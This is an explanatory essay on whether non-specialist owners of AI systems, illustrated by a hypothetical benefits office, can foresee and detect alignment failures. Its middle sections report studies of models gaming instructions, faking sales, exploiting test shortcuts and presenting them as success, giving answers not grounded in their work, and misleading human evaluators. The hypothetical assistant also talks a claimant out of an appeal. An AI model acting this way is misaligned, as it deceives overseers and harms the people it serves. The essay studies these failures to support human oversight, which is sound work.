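# Can non-specialist system owners spot alignment failures in their own AI deployments?

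## System owners, impact assessments and three kinds of failure

An AI impact assessment is a structured form or set of meetings in which an organisation records what an AI system does, who it may harm and how the organisation plans to reduce the risk. Policymakers and researchers borrowed the idea from older assessments of environmental damage, privacy and human rights. *Assembling Accountability*, a Data & Society study of how those older assessments work, says the idea is attractive because it links a description of the system to a decision about who must fix its problems. Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions.

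Assessing an AI system often falls to someone who runs a service. Australian government agencies must name an "accountable use case owner" for each use of AI that the national policy covers. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, this person is accountable for carrying out the assessment, monitoring the system and re-validating the assessment when necessary. The owner should have the skills to identify risks or access to someone who does, and the agency recommends that technology staff share the accountability. A different officer may fill in the assessment form. The agency's *Basic information* says this officer may be a technical or risk specialist, or a policy or project officer from the business side, and that consulting an expert is optional.

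A *system owner* here is the person answerable for a service that uses an AI system, who knows the service but has no training in machine learning. The Australian role is similar, though an agency may well give it to a technologist. An *operator* is someone who uses the system's outputs day to day, such as a caseworker or a clinician. The open question is how well owners can foresee or notice *alignment failures*, cases in which the system pursues or produces something other than what its owner intended.

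### A benefits office with two AI systems

In a hypothetical city benefits office, the system owner is a former caseworker who now manages the claims service. The office has bought two AI systems. One is a model that flags possible overpayments for a caseworker to review. The other is a chat assistant that answers claimants' questions about rules, deadlines and payments. The office judges the assistant by the number of phone calls it saves and by claimants' ratings at the end of each chat.

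The office handles 40,000 claims a year and overpays on 2,000 of them. The model flags 4,000 claims, of which 1,200 are overpaid.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 35,200 | 36,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

So 30% of the flags are right (the model's *precision*), and the model catches 60% of the overpaid claims. If caseworkers picked 4,000 claims at random, they would expect to find only 200 overpayments, a sixth of what the model finds. But each year 2,800 people whose payments were correct go through a review.

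The owner can calculate precision from the reviews, but not the 60%, because nobody reviews the unflagged claims. About one in 45 of those claims is a missed overpayment, 800 in all. To estimate the 60%, she would have to order reviews of some unflagged claims. A random sample of 450 would turn up about ten overpayments.

### Gaming, shift and manipulation

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated measure or instruction without achieving the intended goal. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. The learning method worked, but the designers had described the task wrongly.

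Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. One of their experiments closely resembles the benefits office. A language model acted as a customer-service agent, with instructions to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. Another model played the customers, some friendly and some belligerent. The researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link when the customer was belligerent. Each frontier model they tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the study's eight settings.

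In the office, the assistant gives the rating link to claimants who have had good news and omits it for those whose payments have stopped. The average rating rises even though nobody has had better help. The rating is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, as calls saved stand in for problems solved. Proxies always differ somewhat from goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses far graver dangers, formalises when that difference is a failure. It defines G_H as the expected score of a system's behaviour under the human objective and G_S as its expected score under the specified criterion. The difference matters if raising G_S can select behaviour that breaks the intended requirements; G_S ≠ G_H alone does not establish a consequential defect.

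*Distribution shift* is a change between the conditions a system was built or tested on and the conditions in which it now operates. One AI-specific risk listed by NIST, the US standards institute, is that training data may become out of date for the setting in which an organisation uses the system. Suppose the city's largest warehouse closes and several hundred former staff take up delivery work with irregular pay. The flagging model learned from years in which irregular pay often went with unreported income, so it now flags large numbers of honest delivery riders, although nobody has changed the model.

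*Manipulation* is influencing people's beliefs or choices by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. For example, a claimant asks the assistant how to appeal against a reduced payment. The assistant emphasises how draining appeals are, tells her that most people feel better once they drop the matter, and doesn't mention that her deadline is Friday. She decides not to appeal. A milder, related problem is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. An assistant is sycophantic if it tells a claimant he is right when he insists that cash tips do not count as income.

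These categories overlap. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that can satisfy its users, and so earn a high score, either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The abandoned appeal also fits both descriptions, since it saved the office a phone call. The system manipulated the claimant and in doing so gamed the office's measure, so an owner who watches only that measure will see an improvement.

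### Why faults and break-ins are a different matter

An ordinary software fault occurs when code does something its programmers did not intend. If the nightly import drops the last digit of everyone's income, a developer can reproduce the error, fix it and test the fix. A security breach involves an intruder or someone misusing the system. The office has an IT desk for software faults and a security team for breaches, both with long-established routines. NIST refers organisations to its separate cybersecurity framework for much of the security work.

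An alignment failure can happen while the code runs exactly as written and nobody has broken in. Data & Society call a version of this the "specification dilemma": algorithmic systems do harm when they fail to work as specified, and may do just as much when they work exactly as specified. A bad facial recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but accurate facial recognition can also frighten people away from a demonstration. The technical service indicators are of little help here, because the office's servers could run without interruption all year while the assistant talked people out of their appeals. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, separates monitoring whether a system still works as intended from monitoring its infrastructure and its security.

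These kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in practice. A broken import and a real change in claimants' incomes can look identical on a chart. Even specialists at NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability.

### Four abilities that people run together

"Can the owner spot it?" hides at least four questions, and a person may do well on one and badly on the next.

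*Anticipation* is naming a possible failure before deployment. In a useful assessment entry, the owner states what might happen, to whom, and what would reveal it, for example "the assistant may skip the rating link for angry claimants, so compare links sent with chats held". An entry like "the AI may be inaccurate" would come true of almost any system and doesn't help anyone decide what to check. An owner who lists eighty dangers will probably include the one that occurs, but her colleagues will have no way to pick it out from the list. Specific anticipation is useful because it allows specific prevention. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to use a particular trick generally reduced the gaming, though it did not end it, and they point out that in real deployments nobody would know all the tricks to forbid.

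*Detection* is noticing that a failure is happening in the running system, whether or not the owner foresaw it. An owner who never imagined the missing links may still wonder why ratings and angry phone calls are rising together. Success means catching most real failures early and raising few false alarms. False alarms are hard to avoid because precision varies by chance. The office's model produces about 333 flags a month, of which about 100 are right, so chance alone will move monthly precision between roughly 25% and 35% in nineteen months out of twenty. An owner who raised an alarm whenever it fell below 28% would do so two or three times a year with nothing wrong. Checking a live system also requires true outcomes, which Rao and colleagues report are often delayed, costly or unavailable, as they are for the office's 36,000 unflagged claims.

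The next step is *recognising the cause*. If precision drops to 20% and stays there, the warehouse closure may have changed who claims, the import may be broken, or the vendor may have replaced the model. Caseworkers under a new target may also be closing reviews in half the time and finding fewer overpayments, in which case the model is doing what it always did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that investigators have to trace an observed failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction of these, rather than automatically blaming the objective. A system owner need not explain the mechanism. It is arguably enough if she can tell a change in who claims from a change in procedure and sends the problem to the right people.

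*Knowing when to call for help* matters most when the owner's other abilities are not enough. She succeeds if she settles routine oddities herself and refers problems she can't handle to someone who can investigate them or stop the system before many claimants suffer. An owner who rings the vendor every week will miss nothing, but the vendor will soon stop answering. The organisation shares responsibility for getting this right. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies record who is responsible for detecting errors and, separately, who is responsible for stopping the system if it is causing harm. Participants in NIST's workshops, by contrast, described a situation in which the plan was unclear once somebody had found an anomaly.

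### What owners know and what they cannot see

System owners are worth asking because they know things that specialists don't. The manager of the benefits office knows that hours and incomes shift when the schools close for the summer, that many claimants share a phone, and which rules even experienced staff misread. She also knows that her caseworkers enter a rent of zero for people in shelters because the software has no other option. A data scientist might take those people for homeowners without a mortgage. NIST warns more generally that turning complex human situations into measurable quantities can strip out necessary context. A similar problem arose in Canada, where IT departments often ran the early assessments. One official said in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* that technical experts without a background in law or social impacts may be ill-equipped to complete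 them.

The owner usually does not know which past claims the vendor used as training data, or exactly what the vendor set the model to predict. If the training labels recorded overpayments that investigators had *found*, the model may have learned where investigators used to look. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees, most of them in technology roles, in seven US cities. These employees described vendors who withheld training data, models and accuracy figures, and who would not let cities opt out of new AI features. If IT managers with purchasing power could not get such information, a claims manager is unlikely to do better. The vendor may also change the product after she starts using it. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with rapid vendor releases and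 to check new features before they went live.

System owners are ignorant of this partly because they don't have the relevant documents, so training would solve only part of the problem. A machine-learning engineer in the same role could interpret the documents better but wouldn't have access to them either.

### Direct and indirect evidence

*Direct* evidence on whether owners can do all this comes from studies of system owners who assess or supervise their own real systems, and very little of it exists. *Near-direct* evidence comes from people in adjacent roles, or from owners' recollections. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers prepared questions for municipal staff who had taken part in a fundamental-rights assessment of a working system called Avola. The questions covered who else was involved, what the process had taught staff about the system, and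 why the municipality deployed it without proper tools for evaluating it. The assessors and the system are real, which is rare. But answers to such questions show what staff believe they learned, and finding out what they missed would require an independent record of the system's failures.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and how far it applies to system owners depends on who took part. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students fill in real government and company forms for imaginary products. The students all had some grounding in machine learning but, as the researchers stress, none of a practitioner's situated expertise, which makes them nearly the reverse of system owners. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 members of the public in the United States, who resemble owners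 in their lack of technical training. They mostly knew about failures visible in a chatbot's answers and often did not know about those that begin in design and release decisions. An owner plausibly has the same gaps in knowledge, but she also knows her service well and has a duty to look after it, so the survey may understate what she would notice.

Clinicians and other operators know their field well, but they usually judge one output at a time, while owners see monthly totals and complaints. Results from AI practitioners probably overstate what owners can do with technical evidence and understate what owners know about clients.

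In a study of system owners, the type of task matters as much as the type of participant. An impact assessment completed by a genuine owner is evidence of how well she anticipates failures, but it is little evidence of whether she would detect one, recognise its cause or call for help in time. Testing those abilities requires watching her run a live system with a known failure.

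## Stating the purpose and checking whether the measure matches it

An owner filling in an assessment form first has to state what the system is for. Participants in Dutch assessments found even this difficult. The owner also has to check whether the measure matches that purpose, because the organisation will end up judging the system by something it can count. In the benefits office, the owner writes that the chat assistant should give claimants a correct answer they can act on. Nobody records whether it does, but the vendor's dashboard records "resolved" chats, meaning those after which the claimant did not phone the office about the same matter.

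Of 1,000 chats, 700 have no follow-up call, so the dashboard shows 70% resolved. The owner has her staff contact all 700 people. They learn that 420 got what they needed and 280 simply gave up, so the assistant helped 42%, not 70%. (The true figure may be a little higher, since some of the 300 who phoned may have had a good answer and wanted to hear it from a person.)

She did not need to contact all 700. A random sample of 100 would include about 40 who had given up, and chance would rarely move that number outside 30 to 50, which puts the share helped between 35% and 49%. Nonresponse is a bigger problem than chance, because people who have given up on an office may not answer its calls. If only 60 of the 100 answer and 24 of those had given up, the share helped could be anywhere from 25% to 53%, depending on the other 40, which is still well below 70%.

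### How optimisation widens the gap

The share of chats that count as resolved is R = H + G, where H is the share in which the assistant helped and G is the share in which the claimant gave up without phoning. Here, 70 = 42 + 28. So far the office only has an inaccurate measure. Specification gaming begins when a person or a training procedure starts choosing between versions of the assistant by their R.

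Suppose the vendor tries two changes. One is a clearer explanation of the payment rules, which raises H by 3 points. The other makes claimants answer several more questions before the assistant shows the office's phone number, which raises G by 12 points and lowers H by 2 because some people leave before they reach the answer. R rises to 73% with the clearer explanation and to 80% with the extra questions, so the vendor keeps the extra questions. The gap between measure and goal has grown from 28 points to 40, and the dashboard shows a ten-point improvement even though the service has got slightly worse. This can happen without the vendor intending it. Automated training selects among many small changes in the same way, and nobody reviews them individually.

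Testing more versions and choosing the highest scorer widens the gap between measured and real improvement, even when the measure's error is unrelated to quality. Suppose a version's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, with both quality and error normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, half of a high scorer's lead is then error. The top scorer among 10 versions will look about 10.9 points better than average and be about 5.4 points better, while the top scorer among 1,000 will look about 22.9 points better and be about 11.5 points better. The gap roughly doubles, but so does the real improvement, so optimising a proxy can still be worthwhile. It does harm when the highest-scoring versions get their scores at the expense of the goal, as with the extra questions, and testing more versions makes finding one of these more likely.

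An owner's chances of noticing a gap between the measure and the goal depend on what caused it. Sometimes people chose a measure that never matched the goal, as with the resolved-chats figure, and anyone who knows the service can see why once they hear what the measure is. In other cases the measure is reasonable, but the system scores well in a way nobody anticipated. Knowing the service helps much less then, because the evidence is in logs, transcripts or a test that wasn't used to build the system.

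### Measures that never matched the goal

People often choose bad measures for sensible reasons. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Mostly they made do with the data they had. One wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the measurements already available. Several interviewees set strict cut-offs for predictive accuracy but accepted targets that only loosely matched what they were meant to represent. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is. Where it happens, the system owner receives a model that has been checked much more strictly for accuracy than for whether it suits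 its purpose.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports an audit of a Latin American child-welfare model that scored 3.9 million children and produced monthly priority lists for local childhood offices. The government presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best, though another was closer to a violation of the child's rights. Many children who suffer serious violations never enter such a programme, because there are no places left, a judge decides otherwise, or the case never reaches the agency. The lists therefore directed caseworkers to children who resembled the agency's past cases.

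The accuracy figures did not show this because they measured only how well the model predicted separation. The developers reported an area under the curve of 0.94, which means that the model would rank a randomly chosen separated child above a randomly chosen other child 94% of the time. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the model caught 73% of them when the top 5% of scores triggered an alert. Among 100,000 children, that would mean 5,000 alerts, of which about 219 would concern a child who is later separated, while 81 separated children would get no alert. Even a model that predicted separation perfectly would still have missed the abused children whom the agency never reached.

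The manager of a local childhood office knows that programmes fill up and that judges refuse applications, so she could have objected to the measure without any statistics if someone had told her that "risk" meant "separation". The auditors recommended telling every user this. However, the auditors found the mismatch themselves, with broad access to the data. The commissioning institutions never published the report they received in March 2020, so the evidence is the auditors' own anonymised summary.

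A US health-care case has firmer numbers and is less encouraging about domain knowledge. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. If equally sick patients had had equal chances of selection, the Black share of those selected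 would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm would have passed a check against its own target, which was cost. At the median score, for example, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients. To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Using a target that combined health with cost then reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%.

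Researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same need. Yet the industry routinely predicted cost, and hospitals whose staff knew about unequal access bought the product. The doctors who decided on enrolment corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing the sickest at each score would have made it 26.9%. An owner who works with aggregate data could notice the pattern more easily than a doctor, but only if she thought to compare how ill each group was at the same score.

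One of the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggests a better way to draw on what such people know. A data scientist who worked with veterinary records found that clinicians could not define a diabetic dog in the abstract, but they could read the notes on particular animals and point out which ones the current definition got wrong. After 20 or 30 rounds, the definition was good enough. The claims manager may likewise do better with fifty real cases and their labels than with an empty box headed "target variable". But people close to a service can also prefer a flattering number. Another interviewee built a richer measure of student engagement, and product managers and engineers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about their new features. They preferred a single outcome that they regarded as hard data. The owner of the benefits office has a similar temptation if her superiors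 judge her by calls saved.

Owners may also be the only people who know how past decisions shaped the records. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) distinguishes risk under historical decisions from risk under some other decision. Suppose caseworkers have always phoned new parents early to sort out their changed payments. Few new parents then run up overpayments, so a model trained on those records rates them as low risk, and the office stops phoning them.

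### Systems that find their own shortcuts

A sales quota is an ordinary measure that managers often apply to human staff. In one setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter and could not reach its quota honestly. It could meet the quota by logging someone else's sale or one with too large a discount. This setting was among those with the most gaming. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The later model in each pair gamed its instructions 32% to 170% more often. An office that buys such a model may therefore get this tendency too, however well the owner has worded the purpose.

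Letting a model skip a task it cannot do can make it less likely to invent an answer. In a data-entry task, some models made up an answer for an empty file. Telling them to skip tasks they could not solve brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7%. This approach worked less well in the coding settings. Similarly, the benefits assistant could be allowed to pass a claimant to a caseworker without the dashboard counting it as a failure.

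Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested whether models would take a shortcut when they were free to ignore it. They gave seven AI agents, language models that write and run code over many steps, small prediction problems and told them to get the best possible score on a public test. In one problem the same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the test. The quantity to predict was

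y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

where βᵀx is the part that a general rule can work out from the features x, and b_e is a fixed quirk of entity e that the features do not reveal. An agent could learn the rule. It could also look up each entity's earlier results, which gives away b_e and improves the public score, but is no help with entities it has never met. The researchers kept back a hidden test made up of new entities. In the office, this would be like a flagging model that remembers individual claimants and does splendidly on last year's files, then fails with everyone who applied this year.

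On average, two AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as gamed. In the two problems that required predicting a number, the typical gamed solution had an error about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with a difference of 0.01 for other solutions. Both judges classed 681 runs as gamed, and the researchers had another model classify what the agents wrote about their work in those runs. In 291 of them (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. In another 113, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted it anyway.

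This is a problem for an owner who relies on written summaries. A line such as "matching records by claimant number gave a large gain" would alarm a data scientist, but a claims manager could easily take it as good news. Warning the agents against shortcuts lowered the rate of gaming by only 6.2 percentage points, but it made the reports more candid. Among matched runs that were gamed both with and without the warning, the share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that openly called it invalid or doubtful rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. The warning is therefore worth including if somebody competent reads the reports. These rates do not apply in an office, because Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts in artificial data.

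Sometimes an agent's final answer is right and only the logs show that it didn't do the work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked for such answers in agents' runs on 97 tasks. The Opus and Sonnet models gave them in roughly one run in eight, and GPT-Sol in half. They made up 10 of the 21 GPT-Sol answers recorded as passes. Most often, the agent gave a value that matched the reference answer but did not appear in anything it had read or in the output of any code it had run. The researchers checked all 63 such verdicts for Sonnet and GPT-Sol by hand and confirmed each one. An owner could not trace answers through the logs herself, but she can insist that the vendor keep the logs and that someone independent read a sample.

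Hidden tests have limits too, and failing one is a reason to investigate but not proof of gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025), a study of gaming in programming tasks, started from the idea that a gamed program should pass the tests the model can see and fail the ones it can't. But a legitimate program that is slow or overlooks an unusual case produces the same pattern, and at least one gamed program passed the hidden tests.

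The measure can also be human approval, as it is when the office counts claimants' ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on signals that imitated human approval and then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge a program. After the training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved. People accepted 65.1% of wrong answers in one version of the reading task, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models had become better at making up convincing evidence and at writing faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

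Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the code. The software had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of the reading examples the model did not have enough text to work out the answer, and the program that scored its arguments was never given the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn little except to sound right. When they repaired one version of the reading task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges. The 2024 experiment is still fair evidence that people in a hurry accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right, but poor evidence that ordinary training produces such models. The evaluators were in a similar position to an owner skimming transcripts,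 although she knows the benefit rules and can take longer. Ratings can also reward sycophancy.

### Questions an owner can ask

These cases suggest four questions that need no training in machine learning to ask, though some need a specialist to answer.

1. What recorded event does the system predict, or what exactly raises its score?
2. Who would count as a success although nothing improved for them, and who needs help but leaves no trace in the data?
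3. What does a second measure show, one that played no part in building or choosing the system?
4. What did the system actually do, according to the logs of a random sample of cases?

The table gives a judgement of how each question would have fared.

| Case | Recorded event | People the measure misplaces | Second measure | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved chats | Gives a hint | Exposes it | Exposes it and gives its size | Partly |
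| Child-welfare model | Exposes it | Exposes it | Only with data on children the agency never reached | No |
| Health costs | Reveals the target, which the industry thought reasonable | Exposes it | Exposes it and gives its size | No |
| Withheld rating links | No | Only if she asks whose ratings are missing | Possibly, through complaints | Exposes it |
| BAITBENCH | No | No | Exposes it, with new data | Exposes it to a specialist |
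| Misled evaluators | No | No | Exposes it, with slower expert checking | No, since people read the answers and still approved them |

An owner could have spotted the three badly chosen measures by learning which event was recorded and thinking about who was missing from the record. Both steps take an afternoon if the vendor will disclose the target, but vendors have refused to give cities much less sensitive information. These steps do almost nothing to reveal the shortcuts. To find those, the owner needs a second measure or the logs, which requires a budget and usually a specialist.

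The table makes the questions look more useful than the evidence supports, because they were drawn from the same cases. Nobody in these studies asked system owners the questions before a deployment and counted how many gave a useful answer. The health-cost case is a reason for caution, because the answers to the first two questions were known and hospitals still used the product.

The second measure also needs thought. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model can pass a test against one reasonable proxy when it is actually good at predicting something it should not, such as a person's race or an outcome other than the intended one. In the benefits office, the owner could ask an analyst to compare the flagging scores with confirmed overpayments and with past investigations of the claimant. If the scores follow past investigations more closely than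 overpayments, the model has probably learned the investigators' habits.

Some goals have no good second measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes things that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from things that people could measure if practical barriers did not stop them, such as detailed health needs. Finding out whether a claimant got help takes work, but it is possible, and a caseworker can phone 100 claimants in a few days. The owner should keep the results out of the vendor's performance targets. Once the vendor tunes the assistant to do well in the follow-up calls, the calls become another proxy, and the assistant may end up leaving claimants satisfied at the time of the call but not afterwards.

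## Listing possible harms before deployment

Once the owner has settled on a purpose and a measure, she usually has to list on the assessment form what could go wrong. The system is not running yet, so she has to rely on experience and imagination. Researchers have studied how well people do this and have tried to help them with stories, better forms and lists written by language models. The researchers mostly judged how varied or sensible people's answers were. To find out whether people had foreseen the right harms, someone would have to keep their answers and compare them with what later went wrong.

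### What people name unprompted

For their survey of 960 US adults, Li and colleagues wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, two for each of 12 kinds of failure. About half the participants read only about an ordinary use, such as asking for a nut-free recipe, and said what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was.

When people had to imagine the failure, 27.8% of their answers mentioned poor output, such as gibberish or long-winded replies, and 26.7% mentioned invented facts. People rarely mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. They also rarely mentioned developers failing to explain what a system can do, or uses that developers did not expect. The researchers had written scenarios specifically to bring these failures to mind. However, most scenarios cast the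 participant as the chatbot's user, which may have made people less likely to think about misuse.

People named fewer failures when simply asked to explain their opinion of what the technology can do. 15.3% mentioned invented facts, 10.5% mentioned poor output, and 54.8% had only good things to say. A concrete situation probably helps people name failures, but the two questions are too different for a clean comparison.

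The survey is weak evidence about alignment failures, because none of its 12 categories is specification gaming, distribution shift or manipulation. When the researchers sorted the answers, they counted sycophancy as poor output, along with gibberish, and had a leftover category for "issues of alignment". The participants also differed from a typical claims manager, since 93% of them used generative AI and 274 of the 960 had a degree or work experience in computing.

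Specialists did not always agree about what had gone wrong, even when they could read the whole scenario. Eight people trained in responsible AI, seven of them graduate students, checked the researchers' categories, with four people assigned to each scenario. At least three of the four accepted the category in 21 of the 24 scenarios. They split over a chatbot that failed to name an African country beginning with K, one that kept changing a male doctor into a woman, and one that reproduced long passages from a paywalled article. In four of the 21 scenarios where they accepted the category, most of them thought another one fitted too. For example, a legal letter citing precedents that do not exist could be a case of invented facts or of a product whose makers had oversold it. If specialists disagree this often, an assessment form shouldn't ask an owner to tick the right type of failure. She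 can instead describe what happened, such as the letter citing a case nobody can find.

### Stories and forms

Stories can make a possible failure concrete. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write short stories. In one, a health app rates a construction worker as a high diabetes risk because it records few steps, and his doctor trusts the app over his explanation that his job is strenuous. A benefits manager who reads it might well realize that an app could misjudge her delivery riders in the same way.

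The researchers randomly divided 45 people into three groups of 15 and asked them to describe at least two good and two bad uses of a health product. Everyone had a tutorial. One group then began the task, another first read a story about a benefit and a story about a harm, and the third first discussed such stories with experts simulated by a language model.

| | Tutorial only | Read stories | Discussed stories |
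|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Share in the three commonest categories | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Categories used, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Equivalent number of equally common categories | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Harms classed as loss of agency or control | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The three commonest categories were damage to well-being, loss of a service and loss of privacy. (The paper's abstract gives the 79% as privacy and well-being alone, but those two make up only 55%.) The fourth row comes from the researchers' measure of spread, the entropy

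H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. If people used n categories equally often, H would be log₂ n, so 2 to the power H turns the result back into a number of categories. Stories clearly spread the answers out. They hardly changed how many harms people named, which rose from 4.1 per person to about 4.5.

The last row matters most for alignment failures, because that category includes automated nudging and manipulation. The category did not grow, and a difference of two answers could easily be chance. People who discussed the stories named economic loss, cultural harm and several other problems that the tutorial group had missed, but they were no more likely to think of a system that steers its users.

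Even the increase in variety is less certain than Zhao and colleagues suggest. Two people who sorted the harms into categories agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The discussion group may have repeated ideas from the simulated experts. Zhao and colleagues also report a test statistic of about 686 for the difference between the tutorial and discussion groups, which is implausibly large for 30 people. They seem to have counted computer-generated resamples as extra participants. Most of the real participants came from computing or data analysis, and all had some interest or coursework in AI ethics, so they differed from typical non-specialist system owners.

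Forms more directly influence what people list. In the classroom trial by Johnson and Heidari, teams of students played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and representatives of the users. Each team had part of an 80-minute class to complete a form from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US Chief Information Officers Council. Half the students changed their minds about which of seven values was most urgent for their product. Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, all of whom had used Microsoft's form. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, began to worry about children.

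The students had thought of some relevant problems before they saw a form. Some worried that job candidates would feed an interviewing system the right keywords, though this would be gaming by the candidates rather than by the system. One worried that a chatbot would mislead people with false or radical ideas. After completing the form, more of them suggested remedies as well as dangers. But every team had a form, so the trial doesn't show how much of this change came from the form and how much came from discussing the product with colleagues.

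If owners respond to forms as these students did, putting the question "How could this system score well without helping anyone?" on a form should produce some answers about specification gaming. Without it, owners filling in a form about privacy, bias and security will probably list only those kinds of harm. The trial did not test a question about gaming, and an owner might still answer one vaguely.

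A good template will not help much if people have no time to use it. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*, interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies. They found that a culture of speed, misconceptions about societal impact, poor support and the researchers' relationship with product teams affected whether people thought about harm. They designed a template with these researchers and 16 people experienced in assessment or responsible computing, then tested it with 15 research interns for a week and reported both strengths and limitations. The interns were assessing their own work, as a system owner does, but they had technical training and were not running a service. A week is also too short to learn whether the harms they listed would occur.

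*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) cites a review which found that researchers often evaluate responsible-AI tools for usability but not for whether they achieve their purpose. The paper itself proposes to survey and interview practitioners about how personal experience, employers and the media shape their idea of harm, and it has no results yet. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) began its evaluation by asking 30 design professionals how clear and valuable they found a toolkit. Such ratings are useful to the toolkit's designers, but a system owner can find a tool clear and valuable and still miss a failure that later harms the people her system affects.

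### Lists from crowds and language models

An owner can also have other people and a language model imagine the possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham et al., 2023) presents a tool that starts from a description of the system and a list of ways it might misbehave. A language model suggests who might be affected, and the tool writes an unfinished scene for every combination of affected group and misbehaviour. In one scene, you are a qualified job applicant, the system has judged you unqualified, and "you may be harmed because...". Paid crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, complete the sentence.

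The researchers tried this on five imaginary systems, including one for hiring and one for loan applications. The 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples, and the researchers rejected only 7% as nonsense or not really harmful. They then interviewed nine professionals and academics with experience of responsible AI. All nine found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators, and another had not expected a refused loan to affect someone's mental health.

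Crowd workers and GPT-3 together named more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the hiring system, the crowd workers named an average of 11.1 kinds per affected group, GPT-3 named 10.9, and the combined list had 13.6. But the combined list also contained about twice as many examples. Asking either source for twice as many would probably have added some new kinds too, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from combining the two.

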